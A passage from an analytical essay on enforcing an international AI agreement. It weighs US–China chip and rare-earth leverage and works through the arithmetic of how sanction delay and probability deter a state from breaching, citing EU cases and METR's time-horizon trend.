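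China is harder to pressure with an embargo. Its emerging domestic supply chain already produces capable AI chips, although it still relies partly on foreign equipment. Each year of export controls gives Chinese companies more reason to replace what they cannot buy, so the threat of an embargo may weaken as the controls continue. The United States depends on chips made in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands, and in theory those governments could withhold them. But Taiwan relies on American military support, and the Dutch machines, made by ASML, contain American parts, so neither government would be likely to act against Washington, least of all alone.

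The Executive Council's two members, the United States and China, are therefore also the states that would be hurt least by losing access to chips, or that nobody would dare to cut off. They could still hurt each other, since the United States could tighten its controls on chips and China could stop exporting rare earths, as it threatened to do in 2025. The two rivals would have this leverage without the agreement, which would add some rules and information but little enforcement power.

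### The arithmetic of delay

A penalty that comes late may not outweigh what a state gains in the meantime. Suppose a breach brings a state a gain *g* each month for *M* months. The other members respond after a delay of *D* months with a sanction that costs the state *s* a month, and the probability that they respond at all is *p*. If the sanction ends when the breach does, breaking the agreement pays when

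*g* × *M* > *p* × *s* × (*M* − *D*).

If a breach lasts 12 months and brings the signatory a gain of 1 a month, the total gain is 12. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the members impose a sanction of 3 a month. If the sanction takes eight months to arrive, the signatory's expected loss is 0.8 × 3 × 4, or 9.6, which is less than the gain. If it takes two months, the expected loss is 24, twice the gain. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real gains or losses, but they show how much a few months can matter. The break-even delay here is seven months.

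| Delay before the sanction | Expected cost if the chance of a sanction is 80% | Expected cost if it is 40% | Gain from the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 months | 16.8 | 8.4 | 12 |
| 8 months | 9.6 | 4.8 | 12 |

Halving the chance of a sanction weakens deterrence more than several months of delay do. At a 40% chance, the state breaks even on a breach even if the delay is only two months. Below one in three, the state gains from the breach however fast the members could act, because the expected sanction is smaller than the gain from the first day. If the accused state can veto its own punishment, the chance is close to zero, and shorter deadlines cannot make up for that.

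Shorter breaches need even faster responses. With the original numbers, the break-even delay is always seven-twelfths of the length of the breach, or about ten weeks for a four-month training run and two and a half weeks for a one-month run. The EU's quickest interim orders would have met the first deadline and some would have met the second, but a quick order achieves little if the state ignores it, as Poland did at Turów.

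The members can make up for a slow start by continuing the sanction after the breach ends. In the example with an eight-month delay, each extra month adds 2.4 to the expected cost, so slightly more than one extra month would make the breach unprofitable. The lump sum in Hungary's asylum case served a similar purpose. A government will take this into account only if it believes the others will keep the sanction in place after the breach, when their own exporters want to start selling again.

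A lasting lead in AI would make a breach more attractive. If the model trained during the breach kept bringing the state a gain of 1 a month for another year, the total gain would be 24, which equals the expected cost even when the sanction arrives after two months. Any longer lead would make the breach worthwhile. A decisive military advantage would have no obvious end date, and it might allow the state to resist the sanction.

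In 2022 the EU took about eight months to suspend Hungary's funds after formally opening the case. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. At that rate, a signatory that broke an AI agreement and kept pace with the trend would finish an eight-month case with models that could handle tasks more than four times as long as when the case began.

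The comparison is limited because METR's estimate describes an industry under no treaty. A working agreement would slow the whole field, and an offender working alone and partly in secret would probably advance more slowly. But members that kept to the limit would not advance, so even modest progress would put the offender ahead. The same calculation applies to withdrawal. At the present pace, the horizon could double during Finke's four months' notice and grow about tenfold during the 12 months in the institute's draft, unless the departing state has actually handed over its chips.
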